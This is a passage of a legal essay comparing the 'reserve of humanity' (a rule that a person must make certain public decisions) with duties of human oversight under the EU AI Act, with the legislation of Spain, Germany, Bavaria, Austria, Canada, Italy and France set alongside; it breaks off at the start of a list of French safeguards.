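# Human Oversight and the Reserve of Humanity: When AI Regulation Requires a Person to Decide

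## What is the reserve of humanity, and how does it differ from human oversight?

Human oversight is a duty to make sure people can understand, monitor, override and stop an AI system while it is in use. A reserve of humanity is a rule that a person must make certain decisions, so no authority may fully automate them.

Human oversight and the reserve of humanity both belong to the law on automated decisions, which matters more as public offices use software to check claims for aid, issue certificates and identify likely fraud. A duty of oversight requires that the people around a system be able to catch its mistakes, while a reserve of humanity requires that a person actually make each decision it covers. Suppose that a program refuses applications on its own while a trained employee watches for anomalies and can stop it at any moment. The office may well have good oversight, but it has broken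 any reserve of humanity that covers those refusals, because no person made them.

The phrase "reserve of humanity" translates the Spanish *reserva de humanidad* and the Italian *riserva di umanità*. Administrative lawyers brought it into the debate on AI, so most examples involve public authorities, though the same arguments now extend to courts.

### Automation, discretion and the loop

A fully automated decision takes effect without any person having considered the individual case. In decision support, a person makes the decision using a system's output. Spanish law defines something similar to full automation. Under article 41.1 of Law 40/2015, an administrative act is automated if an authority carries it out entirely by electronic means and no public employee intervenes directly. Juli Ponce Solé, a professor of administrative law at the University of Barcelona, builds on that article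 in *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial* (2024). He calls a decision semi-automated when the machine supports a human who makes the final choice. He mentions Ulrik Roehl's finer scale of six types of interaction between people and machines, but thinks that all six reduce to full and semi-automation.

His example of the tension between person and machine is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when computers reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Petrov had to decide how to respond. He judged the report a false alarm and did nothing.

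Administrative lawyers also sort powers by how much the law leaves open. A power is bound if the law completely determines the decision once the authority has established the facts. In Galicia, in north-western Spain, a resolution of December 2020 automated the grant or refusal of an aid whenever a computer can check whether the applicant meets the requirements. Ponce Solé (2025), in *El derecho a una buena administración, la automatización, los sistemas algorítmicos*, sets this beside a 2023 instruction of the Port Authority of Barcelona. The instruction allows the port to automate a ruling on an application if the criteria are objective and public, so that the user could predict the result before applying.

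A discretionary power leaves the authority a choice or a margin of assessment. The authority may decide on political, economic, aesthetic or technical grounds that the law does not supply. For example, a Spanish statute gave the administration discretion over the revision of certain medicine prices, but a 2014 royal decree made the revision an automatic calculation based on a single parameter. The Supreme Court annulled that part of the decree in October 2015. The case did not involve AI, but it shows that a formula that fixes every answer in advance removes the choice granted by the statute.

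Engineers, and now many lawyers, talk about loops instead. Giovanni Gallone, a member of Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, takes one set of definitions from the legal scholar Erik Longo in *Riserva di umanità, intelligenza artificiale e funzione giurisdizionale alla luce dell'IA Act* (2024). A human in the loop can check each operation and step in at any point. A human on the loop controls the design beforehand and monitors the results afterwards. Longo adds a human in command, who also steers the wider social, ethical and legal effects of using the system.

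Other authors define these terms differently. Pedraza Córdoba, in *Reserva de humanidad y administraciones públicas*, distinguishes them by what the official does with the system's output. With a human in the loop, the output is one element of the official's judgement among others. With a human on the loop, the system makes a recommendation. With a human out of the loop, a person intervenes only if somebody appeals. Ponce Solé, in *The European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, administrative discretion*, uses "human in the loop" for supervision in general. De Luca (2023), in *G. Gallone, Riserva di umanità e funzioni amministrative*, a review of Gallone's book, uses it for the early stage when people enter the data. Given these different uses, the phrase "human in the loop" establishes only that a person acts somewhere in the system's operation, not that the person decides the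 case.

Attribution is a separate legal rule that determines whose act a decision is, and therefore who answers for it and against whom a citizen can challenge it. When an official signs a permit, the permit is an act of the ministry. Italian lawyers call this mechanism *immedesimazione organica*, roughly the identification of the office-holder with the office. In a chapter of de Belvis's *Architetture giuridiche per la transizione digitale*, Stefano Rossa defines it as attributing to a legal person the acts that a natural person performs as its organ.

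A decision can be attributed to an authority even when no person made it. Ponce Solé, in *Some considerations on the relationship between humans and artificial intelligence*, quotes a Catalan provision under which automating an action changes neither which body holds the power to act nor where appeals go. A citizen who receives an automated refusal in Barcelona therefore knows which authority refused, even if no official looked at the file. Some writers think attribution requires more than an identifiable authority. Ragone, in *Principio antropocentrico, riserva di umanità e decisione algoritmica*, ties it to a responsible subject who can give reasons for a choice and answer for it.

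### Where the term comes from

Ponce Solé says he first heard the phrase "reserve of humanity" from another professor, Silvia Díez, in conversation at one of the seminars on legal theory and method that Spanish public lawyers hold twice a year. He claims only to have introduced it into the Spanish discussion of AI in 2019, though Gallone credits him with coining it in an article that year on AI and administrative procedure.

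It reached Italy quickly. According to Gallone, Fabrizio Fracchia and Massimo Occhiena were the first to use it there, in a 2020 book on the internal rules of organisations. Gallone then wrote a monograph on it, *Riserva di umanità e funzioni amministrative* (2023). The Italian constitution does not state such a rule explicitly, so Gallone tries to derive one from its provisions on the person, dignity and public office. The book then examines how the rule applies in administrative procedure and in court.

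Continental constitutional lawyers have long used "reserve" to mean a sphere that belongs exclusively to one power or one source of law, not a stock of something kept back, as the English word suggests. A reserve of law, for instance, is a matter that only a statute may regulate. Gallone uses "reserve of humanity" in the same way, for a sphere that belongs exclusively to the person. In English, Ponce variously calls it "human reserve", "humanity reserve" and "reserve of humankind".

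Legislators have since adopted the phrase. When Galicia passed a law on AI in April 2025, the trade outlet esmartcity.es (2025) listed a reserve "of humanity and of human review" among its general principles. The regional government, the Xunta de Galicia, had included an article with the same heading in the draft. The heading covers both deciding and reviewing, which are different tasks.

### The comparison with career civil servants

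Ponce Solé explains the idea through a well-known rule of Spanish public law. Article 9.2 of the Basic Statute of Public Employees reserves certain public powers for career civil servants. It excludes outside contractors even when they are just as competent, because civil servants have a legal status that protects their impartiality and gives them some resistance to pressure from politicians and private lobbies. Ponce Solé believes that a similar, unstated reason underlies the existing rules that let only humans make certain decisions.

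The comparison is useful because it focuses on who makes a decision rather than whether it is correct. A contractor who reaches the right result has still exercised a power that belonged to someone else. Similarly, an authority could not defend a fully automated decision in a reserved field merely by showing that it was correct.

The comparison with civil servants is imperfect. A legislature could give a contractor civil-service status, but Ponce's case against machines rests on capacities that he thinks they lack, chiefly empathy and the ability to form explanatory hypotheses, which no statute can confer. He also limits his conclusion to the current state of the technology. A reserve based on what machines cannot do is more exposed to change than one based on legal status, so a defender who wants it to be permanent needs another ground, such as the dignity on which Gallone relies.

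### Limitation and supervision

Ponce Solé distinguishes two legal techniques for dealing with automated decisions, limitation and supervision. A reserve of humanity is a form of limitation, in which people decide, through the ordinary means of a democratic state, that an authority may not use AI in a certain way in a certain field. The oversight article of the EU's AI Act is a form of supervision, in which the law accepts the use but requires people to make sure that the system works properly and does not violate anyone's rights. He calls supervision the less drastic technique.

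Ponce proposes a fairly narrow limit, on the full automation of discretionary decisions. He accepts full automation for bound powers, and he accepts AI as an aid to officials who exercise discretion. He also allows exceptions if parliament sets the rules for them by statute, a condition he sums up as "No Automation Without Representation", after the American revolutionaries.

A single provision can combine these techniques. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ponce reads this as a reserve of humanity. The article then lists exceptions, including explicit consent, but a person who has consented keeps at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest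 the decision. Ponce classifies these safeguards as supervision. That label is a little loose, because an employee who reviews one refusal after the applicant complains may know nothing about how the system performs in other cases.

A reserve of humanity and a duty of human oversight can also both apply to the same office. If an official exercises discretion with the help of a high-risk system, the reserve requires the official to decide, and the duty of oversight requires that competent people be able to understand the system and intervene in it. Meeting one requirement does not satisfy the other, because an official may weigh every file conscientiously without knowing that the system's scores are wrong.

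### Three strengths of the term

Writers disagree about what the reserve of humanity means, and the differences can change the outcome of a case. For example, a city might give grants to theatres and leave its officials room for judgement. Under the strictest meaning, the city may not use a program to rank the applications at all. Under a middle meaning, the program may rank them, but an official must decide who gets the money. Under the weakest meaning, the program may produce the decision as long as an official can control, validate or refute it.

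Pedraza Córdoba defines a reserve strictly, as keeping AI systems out of the decision process. She treats it as one way to govern decisions that people and machines share, alongside human-in-the-loop and similar arrangements. Ponce Solé's formal definition, a human decision to exclude AI from certain fields, sounds just as strict. In his 2025 paper he counts as reserves some rules that do keep the technology out, such as the AI Act's restrictions on remote biometric identification in public places. But he mostly uses the term more narrowly than he defines it. The same paper glosses it as a prohibition of fully automated decisions, and his argument about discretion leaves AI a supporting role.

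That is the middle use, and Gallone shares it. The machine supports the human decider but does not replace them. In De Luca's account of the book, the official makes the final choice to adopt or reject the computed result, because the official is the author of the act. On this view, the official may still learn something from a result they reject. Gallone asks for more from judicial decisions. An official exercises an impersonal power that belongs to the administration, whereas impartiality is a personal quality of the judge, so the constitution requires a human decider as well as a human decision.

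Rossa compares the arrangement to rugby, where a video official reviews footage of a doubtful try and tells the referee what happened. The referee still makes the decision and is responsible for it.

Rossa, however, uses the picture to illustrate a rule with weaker wording. Italian administrative judges have developed the non-exclusivity principle, under which an algorithm may not make a decision alone. The process must include a human contribution able to control, validate or refute the decision. Rossa writes that this principle is also known as the reserve of humanity. Scarselli (2023), in *Note in tema di intelligenza artificiale e di digitalizzazione delle attività umane*, another review of Gallone's book, likewise finds that the book's position seems to match the judges' principle. Gallone goes further and argues that the AI Act formally recognises the reserve in court proceedings by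 requiring human oversight of systems that assist judges.

The weak version of the reserve of humanity resembles human oversight because both provide for someone who can step in and set an output aside. But an official who could overturn a thousand results and opens none of the files has that power without deciding anything. Rossa seems to see the difficulty, because he adds a requirement that the formula does not state: a human official must adopt and issue the final measure, and may depart from what the system produced. This addition returns the principle to its middle strength, so the theatre grants do need an official's decision.

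From here on, unless stated otherwise, "reserve of humanity" has the middle meaning, in which software may help but a person makes the final decision. The strict meaning would turn every reserve into a ban on tools, which few of these authors want. The weak meaning is already called the non-exclusivity principle, and calling it a "reserve" too would hide the difference between a person who decides and a person who could have intervened.

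## What does a duty of human oversight require?

A duty of human oversight mainly concerns the person who could intervene. The EU's version, Article 14 of the AI Act, covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as programs that assess claims for welfare benefits. It applies from December 2027 at the earliest. The Act divides the work between a provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and a deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. If a welfare office buys such a program from a software company, the office is the deployer and the company is the provider.

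The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text online. Its first paragraph requires the system to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, and especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

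Because oversight is a means to safer results, it can require less human involvement as the risks fall. Under a reserve of humanity, lower risks do not reduce the human involvement required.

### What the provider and the deployer must do

Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system before selling it, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. In the welfare example, the provider might make the program hold doubtful claims for an official. It might also tell the office to have trained employees check the error rate every week.

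A separate provision, *Article 26* (European Commission), sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor how the system operates. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Article 26(2) also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A junior employee who understands the system perfectly but needs a manager's permission to reject a result would lack the necessary authority.

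Article 26(3) otherwise leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. One office might give every official a share of the oversight, while another might assign all of it to a small technical team that never handles a claim.

### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. Understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies.
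2. Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Suppose the welfare program gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. An overseer who understands the program might know that it does badly with self-employed people, whose income varies from month to month. To interpret a score of 80 correctly, the overseer must know whether it means an 80% chance of fraud or only a place in a ranking. The overseer must also be able to pay a claim despite a high score, and to halt the program if an update makes it flag nearly everyone.

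Unlike the other abilities on the list, the ability to remain aware of automation bias concerns the overseer's state of mind. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but a person can know about the bias and still give in to it, a possibility that experiments on overseers have tested. Article 14 requires the provider to support awareness of the bias, which is easier than getting overseers to resist it.

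The fourth ability comes closest to making a decision, because an overseer who rejects a score and pays the claim has decided that claim. But Article 14(4) governs how the provider supplies the system, and it requires only that the overseer be able to make such a decision.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

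Suppose a stadium lawfully uses such a system and it matches a spectator to someone on a list of banned fans. Two employees must each check that the spectator is the person on the list. Once they confirm the match, Article 14(5) does not require them or anyone else to decide whether the spectator should leave. Even this strict check therefore does not create a reserve of humanity over the resulting decision, although the Act elsewhere bars some police decisions based solely on biometric output.

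The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The rest of Article 14 still applies, so the authority must still oversee the system, but the exception does not make clear whether one person must verify each match. This gap is significant because a mistaken match by the police or a border guard can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

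### No duty to consider each case

Article 14(5) also helps interpret the rest of the article. When the legislature wanted people to check an individual result before anyone acted on it, it wrote that requirement down, and the other paragraphs contain nothing similar. So Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to read the claims that a supervised program refuses, although other law, such as the GDPR, might.

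The article can fairly be read to require a review of every case for some decisions, because oversight must be commensurate with the risks and nothing less would be enough. The provider might also prescribe such a review in its instructions, which the deployer would then have to follow. In both situations, however, the duty to review every case depends on an assessment of the system, and a more accurate model could justify dropping it.

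Article 14 also sets no standard of diligence. It specifies no minimum time per case, no maximum caseload and no share of errors that overseers must catch. It uses words such as "properly", "duly" and "correctly", which leave a regulator to work out how much care is enough.

The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how compliance testing might develop, from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations of whether oversight works. A checklist might cover whether the system has an override button and whether the staff have attended a course. In an empirical test, an assessor might plant wrong results among the right ones and count how many the staff notice. The choice of test matters because an office could easily pass the checklist and fail the empirical test.

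### Most administrative uses fall outside

These duties apply only if the system is AI and is high-risk. To count as AI under the Act, a system must infer from its input how to generate outputs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that this excludes some automated decision-making systems. A simple program that refuses every application above an income limit may produce an automated act under Spanish law and still fall outside the AI Act.

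A system can be high-risk as a product, or as a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party safety assessment under EU law. Annex III will matter more to most public offices. It is an exhaustive list of high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or recover it. The welfare program falls under that entry, but the program that ranks theatres for city grants probably isn't covered by any entry.

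Gallone (2025), in *L'improcrastinabile esigenza di tracciare una via "italiana" per l'intelligenza artificiale*, argues that the uses listed in Annex III are a clear minority of what public administrations do with AI. He contrasts administration with justice, which Annex III covers in much more general terms. An amendment proposed during the drafting of the Act would have treated administrative activity the same way, but the legislature did not approve it, and Gallone infers that the omission was deliberate. Providers and deployers of unlisted systems may have some transparency duties or none, and they can voluntarily adopt the high-risk rules through codes of conduct.

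The legislature has since provided some evidence for his concern. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. A recital in its explanatory preamble discusses bias in systems outside the high-risk category, such as software that scores applications for public permits and licences. Bias in such software can restrict people's rights or keep certain groups from public services. To address this, the amendment lets more organisations process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but it does not extend Article 14 to those systems.

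Gallone concludes that, outside the list, the non-exclusivity principle would not apply and the reserve of humanity would be betrayed unless national law filled the gap. He is right that the oversight duty covers only uses on the list. But he overstates what Article 14 does for those uses, because it does not require a person to decide those cases either. An Italian legislature that wanted a general reserve of humanity would need to write one that covers welfare claims, which are on the list, as well as theatre grants, which are not.

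### The exemption for systems with little influence

A system listed in Annex III can still avoid the high-risk category. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision (European Commission, *Article 6*). The system must meet at least one of four conditions. The following examples of these conditions come from the European Commission's draft guidelines.

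| Condition | Within the exemption | Outside the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling documents as more or less useful |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| It detects patterns in decisions, or departures from them | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Drawing criteria from earlier decisions to propose a new assessment |
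| It performs a preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the case |

The exemption never applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of them such as their reliability, behaviour or economic situation. A program that scores individual claimants for likely fraud would normally do this. A provider also cannot split a system into harmless-looking parts to gain the exemption, because in the Commission's view the parts count as one system if together they materially influence an individual decision.

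Having a person make the final decision does not exempt a system from the high-risk rules either. The Commission writes that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and so does not affect whether Annex III covers it. Human involvement can help show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot avoid the rules simply by requiring an official's signature. If software recommends that an official refuse a claim, Article 14 applies even though the official decides.

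The guidelines oddly set a stricter standard for human review here than Article 14 sets for oversight. The exemption for detecting patterns applies only if the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The Commission reads "proper" as meaningful and comprehensive, and expects the reviewer to consider the system's result together with the material behind the original assessment. That comes close to a standard of diligence, but it is a condition for exempting a system from the high-risk category and does not bind the people who oversee systems that remain in it.

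The provider itself judges whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus simplified the registration but kept it. Authorities can ask to see the assessment, but by then a mistaken provider may already have sold a welfare office a system without the tools for oversight.

### The calendar and the missing guidance

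The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A system already on the market before the Act's cut-off date can generally stay in use without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. But according to the European Commission, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A welfare office using an older system could therefore have almost four more years before Article 14 affects it.

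The legislature blamed the delay partly on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Standards matter because a provider that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to have met the corresponding requirement. A standard for Article 14 could define "effectively" in terms that an engineer can design for and an inspector can test.

The European Commission's guidance does not yet fill this gap. The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, but these guidelines are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. It plans separate guidelines on the requirements themselves. Some national bodies have moved sooner. For example, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a guide specifically on Article 14.

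The Omnibus also weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now they must take measures to support its development. People who oversee high-risk systems still need the competence and training that Article 26(2) requires.

### What makes oversight effective

The most detailed advice from an EU body is *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The paper examines what must be true for a human overseer to improve the outcome, and it also covers automated systems that contain no AI. It expressly offers no legal interpretation, so following it does not prove compliance with Article 14.

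The EDPS adopts four conditions from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a means of intervening, enough information to evaluate the system's decisions, the agency to override them, and "fitting intentions", which means trying to reduce the risks to the people affected. The five abilities and the authority that Article 26(2) requires correspond fairly clearly to the first three conditions, but the Act has no counterpart for the fourth.

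An overseer can have formal agency but lack it in practice, as happened in Poland's employment offices. Between 2014 and 2019, the offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

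In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the problem with oversight was one of intentions. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. In the EDPS's account, they had the power and understanding to override the system, but management set targets that rewarded volume over accuracy, and many notices went out without proper review. Better training or a more prominent stop button would have done little to change those targets.

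Much of the EDPS's advice is therefore for the organisation rather than the individual overseer. Managers should allow enough time for the kind of judgement involved, since checking whether a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than judging whether it shows an offence. Training should include examples of the system's failures. Where time allows, overseers can record their own view before they see the system's answer. Staff also need to know that they will not be penalised for overriding the system.

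Some measures keep attention from fading when errors are rare. Airport security software, for instance, inserts fake threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. Another measure is the four-eyes principle, under which a second person checks the first. The second person can review the first person's conclusion, or both can judge independently. Independent judgment reduces the influence of the first opinion and seems to fit the word "separately" in the Act's rule on biometric matches better.

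The EDPS also recommends regular external audits of how much overseers depend on the system. One audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether officers agreed because the system was good or because they had stopped thinking about its recommendations. To tell the difference, an auditor would need to know what officers did when the system was wrong.

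The EDPS warns that even an organisation that does all this well should not use overseers to justify a defective system. Flawed algorithms often make subtle errors that even trained people miss, and an organisation that counts on staff to catch errors may test its software less carefully. Article 14 is consistent with this warning because it adds oversight to the Act's other requirements.

The EDPS accepts that when an office handles very large numbers of decisions, people cannot review every one in real time and may check a sample instead. It wants the sample to represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and it wants the findings to lead to changes in the system. It acknowledges that sampling usually finds harmful decisions only after they have taken effect, and that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed. Even if an office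 follows these recommendations exactly, a claimant whose file is not in the sample receives a decision that no person has considered.

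## Which decisions does the law reserve for people?

An office can supervise its software well without reading every file, so a legislature that wants a person to decide every case of a certain type needs a separate rule that defines the type. Some laws reserve discretionary decisions for people. Others reserve decisions that could do serious harm, or an entire public function such as judging. In France, whether a person must decide also depends on the kind of algorithm. These criteria only partly overlap, so a computer in one country may make a decision that another country reserves for an official.

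### Discretionary powers

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has been in force since January 2017. According to the text in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, it allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

In German law, an authority has discretion when it may choose what to do once the conditions for acting are met. An inspector who finds a dirty kitchen, for example, may close the restaurant or only warn the owner. An authority has a margin of assessment when deciding whether the conditions are met takes a judgement that courts largely leave to the authority, as when examiners grade an essay. Under section 35a, a program may help with either task, but a person has to decide.

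Section 35a also applies to bound powers, where the law fixes the outcome completely. An official must make even these decisions until a legal provision allows full automation, whereas Ponce Solé accepts full automation of bound powers. Section 35a is looser than his proposal in another respect, because the permission may come from a ministry's regulation rather than an act of parliament.

Section 24 of the same act requires an authority that uses automatic systems to take account of relevant facts that a person supplies and the automatic procedure would miss. In German tax law, for example, a tax return has a field for unusual circumstances, and an entry there sends the return to an official.

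Section 35a is part of an ordinary statute, so other statutes can depart from it. The German tax and social benefits codes let software issue a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Neither code repeats Section 35a's exclusion of discretionary decisions. Instead, they require an official when something about the case is unusual.

Under Article 44.2 of Catalonia's Law 26/2010, authorities may automate only acts that they can adopt through programming based on objective criteria and parameters. This excludes decisions that require an official to weigh one interest against another. An authority might try to get around the limit by turning its judgement into a points table and automating the table. The Spanish Supreme Court's decision on medicine prices suggests that this would fail if the statute gave the authority a real choice in each case.

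The Spanish government's 2021 Charter of Digital Rights states the reserve most directly. It recognises a right to have discretionary decisions reserved for people, unless legal rules provide for automated decisions with adequate safeguards. The Charter is not binding, so a citizen cannot have a decision annulled merely because it conflicts with the text. It also gives citizens a right to an explanation when an official departs from the system's proposal. This helps citizens who lose because of the departure, but it gives officials more work when they disagree with the system.

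All these rules depend on whether lawyers can recognise discretion. Ponce Solé thinks the traditional Spanish concept lacks depth and needs rethinking in light of the duty of good administration. If he is right, a reserve defined only by the word "discretionary" will have unclear limits, and the authority that wants to automate will usually be the first to interpret them.

### Bavaria and Austria in 2026

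Section 35a mainly governs federal authorities. The German states have their own procedure acts, and Bavaria's government wants to do without the federal limit. In July 2026 it introduced a deregulation bill, the *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2026). One new sentence would allow an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means. It repeats the opening words of section 35a but leaves out both conditions. Another sentence would permit fully automatic procedures and the use of AI, subject to other requirements. The government explains that these may come from the constitution or EU law.

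The state parliament has since passed the law with the votes of the governing CSU and Free Voters, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reported. Florian Herrmann, the minister who heads the state chancellery, named grants, public procurement, admission to markets and simple building permits as sensible first uses. Under the law, a Bavarian city that wanted a program to choose which theatres receive grants would no longer face a general rule against it.

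The remaining general safeguards in Bavaria are mostly forms of supervision. The state's Digital Act requires authorities to check fully automatic systems regularly for suitability, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and to provide suitable controls and legal remedies when they use AI. It also allows immediate enforcement of a fully automated administrative act only where a statute authorises it. None of these rules requires an official to decide the case.

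Before the bill reached parliament, the association of Bavarian administrative judges, the Verband der Bayerischen Verwaltungsrichter und Verwaltungsrichterinnen (2026), objected to the draft. It doubted that an AI based on probabilities could weigh the interests in an individual case. It also asked which considerations a court should examine if nobody can tell how the AI reached its result. German judges need to know an authority's considerations because they examine whether it stayed within the limits of its discretion and used the power for its proper purpose, rather than replace its discretion with their own.

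The second objection is stronger because it does not depend on how capable the AI is. A current model can write a fluent statement of reasons for almost any outcome, but a court would still need grounds to believe that those reasons produced the decision.

In the parliamentary debate, Johannes Becher of the Greens called the law a blank cheque. He accepted automation for standard procedures but wanted people to decide where experience and a feel for the situation matter. Horst Arnold of the Social Democrats predicted a flood of lawsuits that would only move bureaucracy into the courts. Herrmann replied that AI support gives decisions a broader base of knowledge, and that people also make decisions that fail in court. His point about support is a good argument for giving officials better software, which section 35a already allows, but it does little to explain why decisions should be made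 without an official.

Austria originally reserved a much wider range of decisions for people. In its explanatory notes to the draft reform, the federal chancellery (Bundeskanzleramt) wrote that section 18(3) of the General Administrative Procedure Act requires a human being to approve an authority's decisions. It concluded that full automation was incompatible with this requirement of an official act of will in each case. The old rule applied to both discretionary and bound powers.

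On 23 September 2026 the National Council, the lower house of parliament, voted to change this, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), a release from parliament's press service. Under the government bill, Österreichische Bundesregierung's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*, the highest competent authority may issue a regulation listing the matters in which full automation is allowed, unless sectoral law provides otherwise. If it issues none, the authority handling the matter may issue one. The bill requires the matter to be suitable in view of its facts, its legal questions and the state of technology, but does not mention discretion.

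Several of the bill's safeguards resemble the AI Act's duty of oversight. The authority must keep a determining influence over the process, be able to intervene in it and check it continually. The system must be sufficiently traceable and have gone through a documented test phase. The authority must publish the list of automated matters online and label each automated decision.

But the bill also lets anyone who receives an automated decision get a human one by objecting within two weeks. The objection itself cancels the decision, and the authority may not automate the new one. This is stronger than a right to have an employee review the refusal, because the automated result no longer stands while the official considers the case. The deadline is a weakness, because someone who is ill, or who does not realise that the program used the wrong income figure, may miss it and lose the chance of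 a human decision.

The authority may also cancel or change an automated decision on its own initiative within two months, and here too a person must make the replacement decision. Süleyman Zorba of the Greens objected that this undermines legal certainty. He also complained that authorities, not parliament, would decide where automation applies, and the bill does give them that power. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, promised clear limits and gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples, but the bill contains no such list. It even extends the procedure to some administrative fines.

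Supporters in the coalition also insisted that the reform would not hand decisions to AI. Muna Duzdar of the Social Democrats described it as the automation of data and information already available. Veit Dengler, an independent member, wanted the law itself to distinguish ordinary automation from generative AI. The bill's general traceability requirement may exclude some models, but it does not make that distinction.

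### Serious effects

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making focuses on how a decision could affect people. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal administration, issued this policy, which binds federal departments. A department first answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places its system on one of four levels. The level depends on the effects on rights, health or well-being, economic interests and the environment, how long those effects last, and how easily they can be reversed.

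At levels I and II, where effects are small or moderate and usually reversible, the directive allows a system to decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where effects are hard or impossible to reverse, the department must provide for human intervention during the process, and "the final decision must be made by a human".

The German and Canadian triggers can lead to opposite results. Suppose a law requires an authority to withdraw a trucker's licence after a third serious offence. The authority has no discretion, so Germany could allow a computer to make the decision. The Canadian approach might well require a human decision because the trucker could lose their livelihood. For a small discretionary grant, section 35a would require an official, while the Canadian directive might not.

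A severity test protects people where an error would hurt most, even if the law seems to leave no room for judgment. It also spares officials from approving thousands of trivial decisions. But it depends on a forecast of the system's effects, and in Canada the department that wants to use the system fills in the questionnaire. If the department underestimates those effects, every case can lose its human decision-maker at once. Under a discretion test, a court can at least read the statute to see whether the authority had a choice.

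EU law also uses severity as a criterion, both in Article 22 of the GDPR and in the Platform Work Directive, which requires a person to make decisions such as closing a worker's account.

### A whole public function

Article 14 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since October 2025, covers the use of AI in public administration generally, regardless of how much choice an official has or how serious the effects are. Authorities may use AI only as a tool to support administrative decisions. Its use must respect the autonomy and decision-making power of the person, who remains solely responsible for the measures and procedures that use AI. The same law leaves medical decisions to health professionals, whom AI may support in diagnosis and treatment.

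The word "support" in Article 14 is better read as requiring a person to make the decision, because a system that issues the final measure alone is not supporting anyone's decision. A requirement only to respect a person's power to decide would be weaker, since an authority could point to an official who had the power and never used it. Sole responsibility adds little, because the law could hold someone responsible for an act they never considered.

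Article 14 covers both welfare claims and theatre grants, so it fills most of the gap Gallone identified. One gap remains because the law applies only to AI. A program with fixed rules may fall outside the law's definition of AI, even though an AI system applying the same rules would need a person to decide. A citizen affected by the simpler program would have to rely on the weaker non-exclusivity principle.

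### The kind of algorithm

France allows more automation in administration than Italy but excludes certain systems. In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, the Constitutional Council upheld a data-protection law that let authorities base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. It reasoned that authorities would still apply rules and criteria they had defined in advance, so the law did not hand over the power to make rules.

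The Council relied on several safeguards:

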